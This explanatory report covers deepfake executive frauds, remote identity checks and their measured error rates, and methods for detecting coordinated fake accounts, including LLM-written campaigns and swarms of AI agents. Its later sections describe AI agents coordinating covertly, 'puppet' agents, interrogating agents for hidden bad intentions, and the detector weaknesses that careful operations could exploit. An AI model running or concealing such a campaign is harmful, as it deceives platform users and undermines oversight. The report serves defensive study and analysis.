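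The police believe that the fraudsters recorded the call in advance, using public videos of the executives, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. The employee introduced himself briefly but had no chance to ask anything. The fake executive then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the fraudsters had not broken into any of the firm's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing.

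The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted the UK headquarters. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss. If Arup had required staff to confirm every new payee by calling the requester on a number from the firm's directory, the employee would have had to make five calls, one for each new payee.

Requiring a second person to approve the payments might not have prevented the fraud. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that the fake executive also deceived other staff in Hong Kong through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A colleague who had already heard from the "chief financial officer" could have approved the payments in good faith.

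More recent frauds seem to have exploited this weakness deliberately. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI to imitate executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes the method. A fake managing director calls about a secret deal, and ten minutes later a fake solicitor calls with the bank details. The second call makes the first more believable and gives the employee someone to check with who is part of the fraud. Nobody has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one of the accused deny them.

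Banks can fall for this too. Fraudsters posed as a chief executive and copied a lawyer's voice to get $108 million out of the Italian bank Fideuram, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026). The bank reportedly had not recovered about €36 million of it by September.

### Opening an account through a phone camera

Remote identity proofing means establishing who someone is without meeting them. The current US standard for it is part of SP 800-63-4, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2025. Federal agencies have to follow it, and other organisations can choose to. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the process, which for a customer opening a bank account on a phone usually goes like this:

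1. *Document check.* The customer photographs a driving licence. Software looks for security features, compares the barcode with the printed details and checks that the camera is looking at a physical card. The service also compares the details with a reliable record, such as a government database.
2. *Face match.* The customer takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the licence.
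3. *Liveness check.* Software tests whether the face belongs to a real person who is there at that moment. An active check asks the customer to do something, such as turn their head. A passive check only analyses the images.

The service then sends a notice to an address or phone number it has confirmed, so the real owner of the identity can object if somebody else opened the account.

Each step stops a different fraud. A thief using someone else's genuine licence should fail the face match, and one who holds up a photo of the owner should fail the liveness check. But a thief with a forged licence that shows the victim's name and the thief's own photo passes both, because the thief is present and matches the picture. Only the document check, or a comparison with the photo in the issuer's records, can stop this fraud.

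### How often the checks are wrong

Testers measure how often a system accepts attacks and how often it rejects genuine people or documents. The second rate is the same as a fraud detector's false positive rate. Making a system stricter usually lowers the first rate and raises the second, so neither is very informative alone.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested all three steps in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It published the results without company names, though some companies have since said which system was theirs.

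| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document check 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Document check 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Passive liveness check 9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active liveness check 5 (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Active liveness check 2 | 0% | About 6% |

The document checks did worst. Only one of the seven systems met the department's minimum standards for both error rates, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Document check 4 was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine licence.

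NIST allows a document-checking system to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Someone who submitted ten different forgeries, each with an independent 10% chance of being accepted, would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A service therefore also has to detect repeated attempts from the same device or address.

Face matching went better, with 10 of the 16 systems meeting all the minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems rejected more than half of genuine customers. The median system also wrongly matched impostors about 11 times as often when they were demographically similar to the person in the photo. Only seven systems had acceptable error rates against such impostors. This test is more realistic because a thief with several stolen licences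 will choose one from someone who resembles them.

The choice of supplier matters a great deal for liveness checks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum security standard, compared with three of the six active ones. The successful passive system took 2.3 seconds, while Idemia's active check took 23. The failure of the other 11 passive systems suggests that most passive checks are still weak, although Paravision (2026), which makes the one that passed, presents its result as a shift in the market.

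An earlier round of the same programme, with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, found a similar spread. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four of the 21 liveness systems stopped every attack, while one accepted 88% of the photos that testers showed it on screens or paper. A bank should ask its supplier for independent results, and be wary of a supplier that took part in the tests but won't say which system was its own.

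### False video that never passes through the camera

All these liveness results concern presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds false video into the software behind the camera. A liveness check that is good at recognising screen surfaces may not help, because the injected video need not show one. A system that accepts only 1.7% of presentation attacks could therefore do much worse against injected video.

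For several years, criminals have used generated faces to get past identity checks. According to the Hong Kong government, police there arrested nine people in August 2023 who were suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, in a case involving HK$200,000.

Temoshok and colleagues consider every kind of remote proofing vulnerable to injection in some way, including a video call with a trained member of staff. Liveness checks help by forcing the fraudster to produce a more convincing fake, but they aren't enough to rely on. Their standard therefore requires services to look for signs that the video doesn't come from a real camera, such as software posing as one, and to analyse the images for traces of manipulation. Staff on video calls must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the customer to pass an object between their face and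 the camera.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that services authenticate the camera or the device itself. A phone can do this by signing a statement about its hardware and software with a built-in secret key. This seems a more durable defence than image analysis, because the traces that image analysis detects may disappear with the next generation of open-weight models, whereas a more realistic face doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But customers with old phones or ordinary webcams may not be able to provide a signature, so a service that required one would have to offer them another way to prove their identity.

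### How well people recognise copies

Listeners are poor at recognising cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants mistook a clone for the real speaker in about four out of five comparisons. They recognised AI-generated voices as fake in only about 60% of cases.

People are better at spotting computer voices that don't imitate a particular person than at spotting clones. In one experiment from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 listeners scored an average of 1.30 on these generic voices, on a scale where zero means guessing. That is equivalent to about 74% accuracy for a listener who doesn't lean towards either answer. A scammer pretending to be somebody's son would use a clone, so the lower figure for clones is more relevant.

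Faces are at least as hard to check. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real from generated portraits, and they were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people first learned what flaws to look for and then received feedback after every answer. Their accuracy was 59%, and it didn't improve as they went along.

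The participants in these studies knew that some of the voices or faces might be fake and could concentrate on spotting them. The teacher had no warning and was frightened for her son. She knows his voice better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, but a bad phone line would hide some of the differences between his voice and a copy.

Even if training makes people modestly better at spotting fakes, the improvement is hard to use. Suppose someone judges both real and cloned voices correctly 60% of the time, and one in every 1,000 calls from relatives is fake. Of every 1,000 calls, they would wrongly suspect about 400 genuine ones and still have a 40% chance of believing the fake one. Most people would soon stop acting on their suspicions. Training also goes out of date quickly, because developers are trying to remove the flaws that people learn to spot.

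The Hong Kong police suggest asking a video caller to turn their head and watching for anything odd. This would have exposed the Arup recording, which couldn't respond. It is a much weaker test of a live deepfake, and a caller who passes it may seem more trustworthy than before. IFEC's *AI scams* (2025), from Hong Kong's investor education council, also lists two pieces of police advice that should last longer: agree on a code word in advance, and confirm any request for money through other channels. Neither depends on how good the imitation is, though a family has to remember not to reveal the word to a caller who claims to be their son and says he has forgotten it.

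### Checks that do not depend on appearance

A face or voice makes a poor password because it isn't secret. Anyone can photograph a face, and many people have posted recordings of their voice. For this reason, the login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) bans voice comparison and allows face recognition only together with something the user has, such as a phone or security key.

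| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or security key | Someone has the registered device or key and is logging in to the real site | The customer may be acting on a scammer's instructions |
| Calling back on a known number | Whoever answers has access to that number | Someone may have hijacked the number or altered the directory |
| Approval by two people | Two members of staff agreed to the payment | The same fraudster may have deceived both |
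| Authenticated caller identity | The caller had the right to use the displayed number | Anyone could be speaking |
| Digital identity wallet | A trusted issuer signed the details, and someone unlocked the wallet | The issuer may have made a mistake, or the owner may be under pressure |

Fake login pages defeat typed codes but not passkeys, so NIST requires services at its middle level of login security to offer at least one method that resists phishing. Many passkeys synchronise between a user's devices, which makes a lost phone less of a problem. But copying the key creates another place to steal it from, so NIST excludes synchronised passkeys from its highest level.

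None of this would have helped the teacher, who made the payment herself. A better login method proves that the bank is dealing with its customer, but the bank still needs the warnings and delays on the payment itself to find out whether someone has lied to her.

A call-back works only if the number comes from a source the fraudster doesn't control, which rules out any number given in the suspicious email or by the supposed solicitor. The employee should hang up first and find the number in the company directory or an old contract. Calling back takes a few minutes per payment, which is trivial for a transfer of HK$13 million, the average in the Arup case.

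Two-person approval works best when the second person makes their own enquiries. Suppose a fraudster has a 30% chance of fooling each approver. The fraudster gets past both 9% of the time if they judge the request independently, but 30% of the time if the second simply trusts the first. Having the second approver make the call-back would combine the two checks with little extra work.

Since 2021, large phone companies in the US have had to sign calls digitally so that the receiving company can check whether the caller had the right to use the number shown on the screen. This makes it harder for a scammer to display the number of the victim's bank or son. But the signature can get lost when a call crosses older networks, and signing doesn't cover WhatsApp or video meetings, which the Arup fraudsters used. A valid signature could also make a scam call from a legitimately rented number look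 more trustworthy.

A digital identity wallet holds credentials on a phone, such as a driving licence signed by the issuing authority. Software can check the signature exactly, instead of estimating from a photo whether the card is genuine, so a wallet addresses the weakest of the three steps in the department's tests. Under Temoshok and colleagues' rules, a customer can prove their identity at the middle level by unlocking the wallet and presenting the signed details, without a selfie. The authority still has to identify people properly before issuing credentials, because a credential issued to the wrong person would pass every later check.

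These cryptographic checks have an advantage over almost every other defence in this field, because a better open-weight model doesn't make a well-made secret key easier to guess. It does make a cloned voice more likely to fool a listener and a false video more likely to fool a camera. Defenders who base a decision on a key instead of on how someone looks or sounds can therefore stop worrying about how good the next model is for that decision, although fraudsters will then have more reason to deceive the person who holds the key.

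### Who strict checks shut out

Several checks in a row can reject many genuine applicants, even if each check is reasonable. Suppose a service rejects 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, the most NIST allows. Suppose its liveness check also rejects 5% of genuine customers, the maximum in the department's tests. If these errors are independent, about 15% of genuine applicants fail on their first attempt.

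In the earlier test round, active liveness checks wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Older customers would therefore be more likely to be locked out by a measure meant to protect them. The median passive system in that round made no such errors, so many of these rejections look avoidable, provided the bank can find a passive system that also stops attacks.

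NIST tries to limit such gaps. Its standard allows the face-matching error rate for any demographic group to be at most 25% above the overall rate, so if a system rejects 0.6% of everyone, it may reject at most 0.75% of older people. For people who can't complete the normal process, such as those who are homeless, have a disability or lost their documents in a disaster, the standard recommends "trusted referees", trained staff who can consider unusual cases. Referees cost more than software, and fraudsters can try to persuade them, so they also have to learn the signs of coercion and manipulation.

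Face checks also create a privacy problem, because customers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Services that follow the standard must publish how they delete biometric data and get explicit consent before collecting it. For logging in, NIST prefers that the customer's device do the comparison, since a central database is a more attractive target. It also requires an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.

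At the middle level of identity proofing, one such alternative is a code sent by post to an address the service has confirmed. Collecting thousands of letters from thousands of homes is slow and expensive for a criminal, and language models don't make it much easier. However, customers have to wait for the letter, and a relative at the same address could open it.

### When somebody says they have lost their phone

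A fraudster who can't get past a passkey can claim to have lost it, and the bank must then rely on its recovery process to check his identity. NIST's guidelines for accounts at the middle security level accept two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus another login method already linked to the account, or a repeat of the original identity check.

A scammer has about a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a code, because it has at least six digits and the service must stop accepting attempts after 100 failures. Persuading the customer to read it out is much easier. Codes sent by text expire after ten minutes, but that doesn't protect a customer who is on the phone with the scammer when the message arrives. Repeating the identity check avoids this problem but again exposes the service to the forged documents and fake video that the passkey had made irrelevant.

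Making account recovery stricter can lock out many more customers than it protects. Suppose 20,000 of a bank's customers lose access to their accounts in a year, and fraudsters attempt another 500 recoveries. A check that accepts 5% of the fraudulent attempts and rejects 5% of the customers lets fraudsters into 25 accounts and locks out 1,000 customers. If a stricter setting halves the first rate but doubles the second, the bank protects about 12 more accounts but locks out another 1,000 customers.

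It may be better to let people back into their accounts but limit what they can do at first. NIST already requires services to notify the customer after a recovery. A bank could send that notice to every address and phone number it had on file before the recovery, and block large payments for a few days. If the recovery was fraudulent, the real owner would have time to object. A genuine customer who needed to pay for a house that week could visit a branch.

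## Detecting accounts that secretly work together

A bank checks each customer's identity, but most social media platforms let people post under any name they like, so one person with fifty accounts can pass for a crowd. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term Facebook popularised in 2018, means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected.

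The definition requires both coordination and hidden identity. A trade union that asks its members to post on the same morning is coordinating them, but openly. Someone who complains about their boss under a false name is hiding their identity but isn't working with anyone. A lobbying firm that runs fifty accounts of invented local mothers, all opposed to the same wind farm, meets both conditions.

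Platforms have good reasons to judge this behaviour rather than whether the posts are true. Much of what influence operations publish is opinion, and some of it is true. The fifty mothers could be complaining about a hospital that really is closing. Many real people also share false claims sincerely, and a rule against fake crowds doesn't penalise them. Platforms can apply the same rule to both sides of an argument, in any language, without a fact-checker.

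Reading posts one at a time does little to enforce a rule against accounts secretly working together, because each post may look ordinary. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) points out that investigators have to study how the accounts interact.

### From shared links to a suspicious cluster

Many detectors follow a general method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out and tried on five Twitter campaigns. They assume that genuine users act fairly independently, so a surprising resemblance between two accounts needs an explanation. The method has five steps:

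1. *Record each account's actions.* These might be the web links it shared, the posts it reposted, its hashtags, its images or the times at which it posted. Accounts with very few actions drop out, because there is too little to compare.
2. *Weight rare actions more heavily.* Thousands of strangers may share the same newspaper story, but few will share the same page from an unknown website.
3. *Compute the similarity* between every pair of accounts.
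4. *Keep the strongest ties.* In their study of reposts, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5%.
5. *Examine the clusters* of accounts that remain connected. At this point a person should read the posts.

For web links, the usual weight in the second step is

weight = times the account shared the link × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the link. The similarity between two accounts is then

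similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

where a and b are the two accounts' weights for each link. The result runs from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when they share the same links in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing an election. A newspaper story has 500 sharers, which gives it a weight of 0.69. Two articles on an obscure news site have five sharers each (5.30), and a football club's page has ten (4.61). Four of the accounts look like this:

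| Account | Newspaper story | Obscure article 1 | Obscure article 2 | Football page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.69 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.69 | 5.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 4.61 |

Bob and Cat have one link in common, so the top of the formula is 5.30 × 5.30 = 28.1. The bottom is 7.49 × 5.34 = 40.0, so their similarity is 0.70. Ann scores almost 1.00 with Bob and 0.71 with Cat. Dan scores 0.02 or less with everyone. If we keep only ties above 0.5, Ann, Bob and Cat form a cluster that excludes Dan.

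Without the weights, Cat would be as similar to Dan as to Bob (0.5 in both cases), because a story that half of all accounts shared would count as much as an article that only five shared. Even with the weights, the cluster doesn't prove that the accounts secretly work together, because Ann, Bob and Cat might all be friends of the person who runs the obscure site.

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, improved the fourth step. Two friends with the same tastes may have one very strong tie, whereas an account in an influence operation tends to resemble dozens of others, perhaps only weakly. They therefore scored each account by its position in the whole network:

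score of an account = (1/λ) × sum of the scores of the accounts tied to it

where λ is a constant for the network. An account scores highly if it has ties to many accounts that also score highly. On Twitter data from campaigns in six countries, keeping the high-scoring accounts instead of the strongest ties raised precision by 0.42 on average, without losing much recall. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the operation, and recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector finds.

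### How well the method finds known operations

No single kind of action works for detecting coordinated accounts in every operation. In the data that Luceri and colleagues used, the network of shared web links contained 94% of the Russian operation's accounts but only 44% of the Cuban one's. The repost network contained 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. A network combining five kinds of action contained between 84% and 97% of the accounts in every case. A classifier trained on accounts that Twitter had already identified then reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 across all the countries together.

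Later tests are less encouraging. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 operations and asked how much of the resemblance between accounts could be due to chance. Two strangers may post at the same moment because they both get home at six, or because a story has just broken. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same thing, the researchers calculated p, the probability that independent accounts would act so close together, and gave the pair a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts.

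An operation shows up as a group of accounts with raised scores. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, the fast statistical tests they analysed need the group's average score to exceed

√n / (k − 1)

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1 to be detected, which corresponds to chance probabilities of about one in seven. A group of 11 needs an average score of 10, which corresponds to about one in 60,000. An operation that divided its accounts into small cells with no actions in common would therefore be much harder to find.

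Combining M independent kinds of action with equally strong signals would lower the threshold by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in practice. The researchers looked at seven kinds, but the average pair of accounts had only 1.34 of them in common.

Their best result for a single kind of action, reposts, was a median F1 of 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low. In an earlier comparison of 20 methods on the same operations, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), the best method had a median of 0.39. The researchers did help the new method by giving it the number of accounts to look for.

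They also found that a tight cluster is very weak evidence of an operation. Under one of their definitions of chance, the signal was too faint for reliable detection in ten combinations of operation and action. The method still found significant structure in all ten, but the accounts it picked never matched the real operation better than a random selection would.

The benchmark may also make the detectors look better than they are. They separated the operations from ordinary accounts best when they used the crudest definitions of chance, which ignore people's daily habits and viral stories. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that these operations were barely trying to blend in, perhaps because Twitter caught only the careless ones. A careful operation might be much harder for the same detectors to find. The ordinary accounts were also less active in the data, with at most 100 posts each, which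 may have made them easier to tell apart from the operations.

In real use, a detector also has to find a few coordinated accounts among a very large number of others. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, tested a method under such conditions on five operations, and it did 76 to 580 times better than a naive baseline. But if the baseline's average precision were one in 10,000, even a 580-fold improvement would raise it only to about 6%.

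### What changes when a model writes the posts

Copied wording used to be the easiest sign of coordinated accounts. A language model can write fifty differently worded posts with the same message, and readers won't notice. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

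Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this hurts detection. They collected more than a million messages from 195 Telegram channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran alongside other news. They then designed 20 variants of a fictional campaign and had an open-weight model write the posts. Each campaign had between five and 20 fake channels, which mostly posted ordinary comment on the news as cover. The researchers mixed these posts into the real data without publishing anything. They knew which channels were fake, so they could measure detection errors.

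The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A detector that guesses at random would score 0.5.

| Signal | Campaign that doesn't hide it | Campaign that does |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords the message) |
| Same web links | 1.00 | No use (the posts contain no links) |
| Posting in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
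| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day instead of four) |

The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so an English post and its Russian translation get similar lists. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those that mixed languages. For quieter campaigns, an analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake, even though the detector's scores still look respectable. The others would have been real channels that happened to resemble one another.

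Detection may get harder still if ordinary users also write with AI. When the researchers replaced the real channels with simulated ones, all run by the same model, every detector failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the whole platform looked like one campaign. This is an extreme case, because real people use several models and still write some things themselves.

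Older detection methods sometimes still work on accounts that post AI-written text. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested several detectors on a real network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content, and on 32 other campaigns from Twitter. Their own detector represents an account's actions as a string of letters, such as T for a post and r for a repost, and measures how much the pattern changes from one session to the next. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways.

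| Detector | ChatGPT network, precision / recall | 32 other campaigns, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Same reposts | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.71 |
| Same hashtags | 1.00 / 0.21 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| Same posting times | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.95 |
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column probably make the task look easier than it is. Researchers had collected the data on the genuine accounts years before ChatGPT existed, so those accounts could hardly have reposted the same things at the same times as the bots.

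Half of the accounts in each test were fake. A precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.88 therefore imply that the detector flags about 11% of genuine accounts. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were fake, it would find 88 of them but also flag about 1,080 genuine accounts, so only about one in 13 flagged accounts would be fake.

An operator can use a model to reword posts, but this doesn't remove the other links between the accounts. Fifty accounts may log in from the same three phones, have websites on the same server, and pay for adverts with the same bank card. The operator can buy more phones and cards, but that makes each fake account more expensive. To serve their purpose, all fifty accounts also have to promote the same candidate or cause at some point.

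### Groups of AI agents

So far the model has only written posts for a human operator. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that cooperate, imitate the way people behave in communities and adapt as they go. An ordinary botnet follows a script until the platform removes it, whereas a swarm could notice which of its accounts get suspended and change how the rest behave. The paper describes where the technology is heading and says that the eventual impact isn't settled. One of its 22 authors is Filippo Menczer, who helped to develop the similarity method.

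Some coordination among LLM agents seems to come easily. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network in which ten agents promoted a political candidate to 40 agents playing ordinary users. In one version the ten agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular votes on strategy. Knowing their teammates made them coordinate almost as strongly as voting did.

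An investigator may therefore never find detailed orders, because nobody had to give any. But the better-informed agents reposted the same things, wrote more alike and formed denser networks, which are the signs existing detectors use. Orlando and colleagues didn't ask the agents to avoid detection, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have hidden.

Researchers have also tried to find fake crowds on a social network for AI agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for "puppets", agents that seem independent but share an operator. It flagged any agent that did at least one of four things:

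- posted more than 847 times in three months (410 agents)
- posted at least three times in a row with less than a second between posts (98,504)
- published near-duplicates of its own or other agents' posts (80,960)
- posted to the same thread as more than ten others within five seconds (27)

Together these signals flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66%. In a hand check of 200 flagged agents, 94% were puppets. That precision is good, but it still implies about 6,900 false flags. The signals wrongly flagged about 10% of honest agents if every unflagged agent was honest, and a larger share if some were puppets. The sample contained only flagged agents, so it can't show how many puppets the signals missed. Nearly all the detections came from sloppy habits, such as posting three times in a second, which an operator could easily fix.

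*Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) tests a different approach, a system called Bot-Mod that questions individual agents to detect hidden bad intentions. Bot-Mod found about two-thirds of the malicious agents, while the best method that relied only on their posts found about half. Part of that gain came from accepting more false alarms. When both were set to wrongly flag 5.5% of honest agents, Bot-Mod found 60% of the malicious ones and a simple content check found 50%. On unfamiliar cases, with both wrongly flagging 9.2% of honest agents, the figures were 66% and 54%.

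Questioning works on agents that are built to answer, but on an ordinary platform, an account that ignores a moderator's questions may belong to a busy person. Bot-Mod also judges agents one at a time, so a platform would still need to find out which ones work together.

### CopyCop and the missing witness

In March 2024 the security company Recorded Future identified a network of fake news sites, apparently run from Russia, which it named CopyCop. The sites posed as American, British and French media. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes how the network used AI to rewrite real news outlets' articles with a political slant, for example to criticise Western policy on Ukraine.

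CopyCop added about 300 more sites in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents evidence that the network had switched from Western AI services to running its own uncensored models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.

Meta could not see what CopyCop asked its copies of Llama 3 to write. A company hosting the model might have noticed the requests for slanted articles before the articles appeared online, and could have warned the platforms. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that it caught misusing its models.

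Outsiders could still study what the network published, and the network made mistakes. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* shows two influencers using the same script word for word to promote material from a CopyCop site, within 20 minutes of each other. The similarity method is very good at catching this kind of copying. But CopyCop already had a model that could have reworded the script, so the next operation may not be as careless.

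### What platforms see and what researchers see

| Evidence | Company hosting the AI model | Social media platform | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Yes, unless the operation runs its own copy | No | No |
| Shared logins, devices and phone numbers | Only for its own customers | Yes | No |
| Payments | Only for its own service | For adverts it sells | Only what a public advert library shows |
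| Public posts and their timing | No | Yes | If the platform gives access |
| Connections across platforms and websites | Rarely | In part | Yes, where the material is public |

Platforms have much better evidence than outside researchers for detecting coordinated fake accounts whose posts are well written. If fifty accounts posing as mothers log in from the same three phones, it hardly matters how different their posts are. Researchers have to infer the connection from public behaviour, and generated text makes this harder. But they can follow an operation from a fake news site to Telegram and then to X, while each platform sees mostly its own part. They can also publish findings that a platform might prefer to keep quiet.

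Researchers depend on platforms for labelled examples too. Twitter released more than 141 datasets on operations linked to 21 countries, according to Luceri and colleagues, though it never fully explained how it had identified the accounts. Most of the tests described here use those datasets. Twitter stopped releasing them after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and it ended free access for academics in 2023. Detectors for today's AI-written campaigns are therefore trained largely on accounts that people ran by hand or with simple software.

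Other platforms disclose less than Twitter used to. Meta publishes reports on the networks it removes, and the one for early 2025 covered operations from China, Iran and Romania. Readers can learn an operation's tactics from these summaries, but can't use them to check Meta's decisions or test a detector. In August 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a library that has stricter access rules. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that Telegram publishes no data on takedowns, so they had to invent their own campaigns.

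EU law may improve researchers' access to platform data. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to public data for studying risks such as election interference. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were in breach of this requirement. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

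Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. A national regulator vets them and their plans for keeping the data safe. In principle, a team could ask for anonymised records of which accounts shared a device and use them to check how often the similarity method is right. But the platform can object if releasing the data would endanger its security or its trade secrets, and it may well argue that releasing these records would endanger both.

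The United States has lost much of its capacity to do this work. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had investigated many such networks, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI task force that had passed tips about foreign operations to the platforms, and CISA put on leave staff who worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on the subject.

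Officials defended these cuts by saying the work had led to the censorship of Americans. But investigating fake accounts doesn't require judging opinions, and closing the FBI task force also ended warnings about foreign intelligence services. Still, the worry that detectors can harm people expressing their own opinions has some basis.

### Real activists who look like a fake crowd

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. All 404 accounts in the largest cluster on 22 October were using an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president messages calling for stricter gun control whenever it recorded a death from gun violence.

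The detector correctly identified these accounts as coordinated, but it couldn't show whether they were deceiving anyone. Signing up for a campaign app is much like signing a petition. If Twitter had automatically suspended every account in the cluster, it could have silenced hundreds of campaigners two weeks before an election. Share buttons on news sites cause a similar problem, because everyone who presses one posts the same words. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds that memes and viral trends can make people act alike without any plan.

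These detectors wrongly flag some groups more often than others. The detector that compares meanings found eight of the ten fake channels in the quietest Telegram campaign only by also flagging 16.6% of the real channels (about 32). It flagged roughly 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. In another test, a detector based on similar wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels. The exact percentages mean little because some of these groups were very small, with only eight channels in the Israeli group. Channels that repeat the same sources as their allies were most at risk of being wrongly flagged, and many political movements communicate this way.

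People whom a campaign has persuaded are at particular risk of being mistaken for its members. In the simulated version of Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated the fake campaign's message in their own words, and the detectors flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A platform that acted on those flags would punish people the campaign had fooled.

A stricter threshold reduces these errors. Luceri and colleagues found one that kept precision above 99%, but it missed more of the operation. That tradeoff seems right when the penalty is suspension, since a wrongly suspended activist may lose years of contacts just when they need them. When the evidence is weaker, a platform could ask the account holder to confirm a phone number, or stop recommending the posts while a person investigates. It could also require a second kind of evidence, such as shared devices, before removing a whole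 cluster.

Users in the EU have a right to know why a platform suspended them and to appeal. Appeals also give the platform a rough measure of its mistakes, and publishing the results by political community would show whether those mistakes fell mostly on one side. Campaign groups can help moderators by saying openly that they asked their members to post, because open coordination doesn't break the rule.

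## Making fake accounts costly and limiting what they achieve

A platform that can't tell coordinated fake accounts from real activists can still use defences that apply to every account. It can make accounts harder to obtain, restrict what new ones can do and reduce what anyone gains from having thousands of them. An honest user caught by mistake usually faces only a short wait or an extra check.

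### What 10,000 accounts cost

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone because they assume phone numbers are hard to collect in bulk. Vendors get round this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, receive the codes and pass them on to customers. One SIM can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can sell the same number many times.

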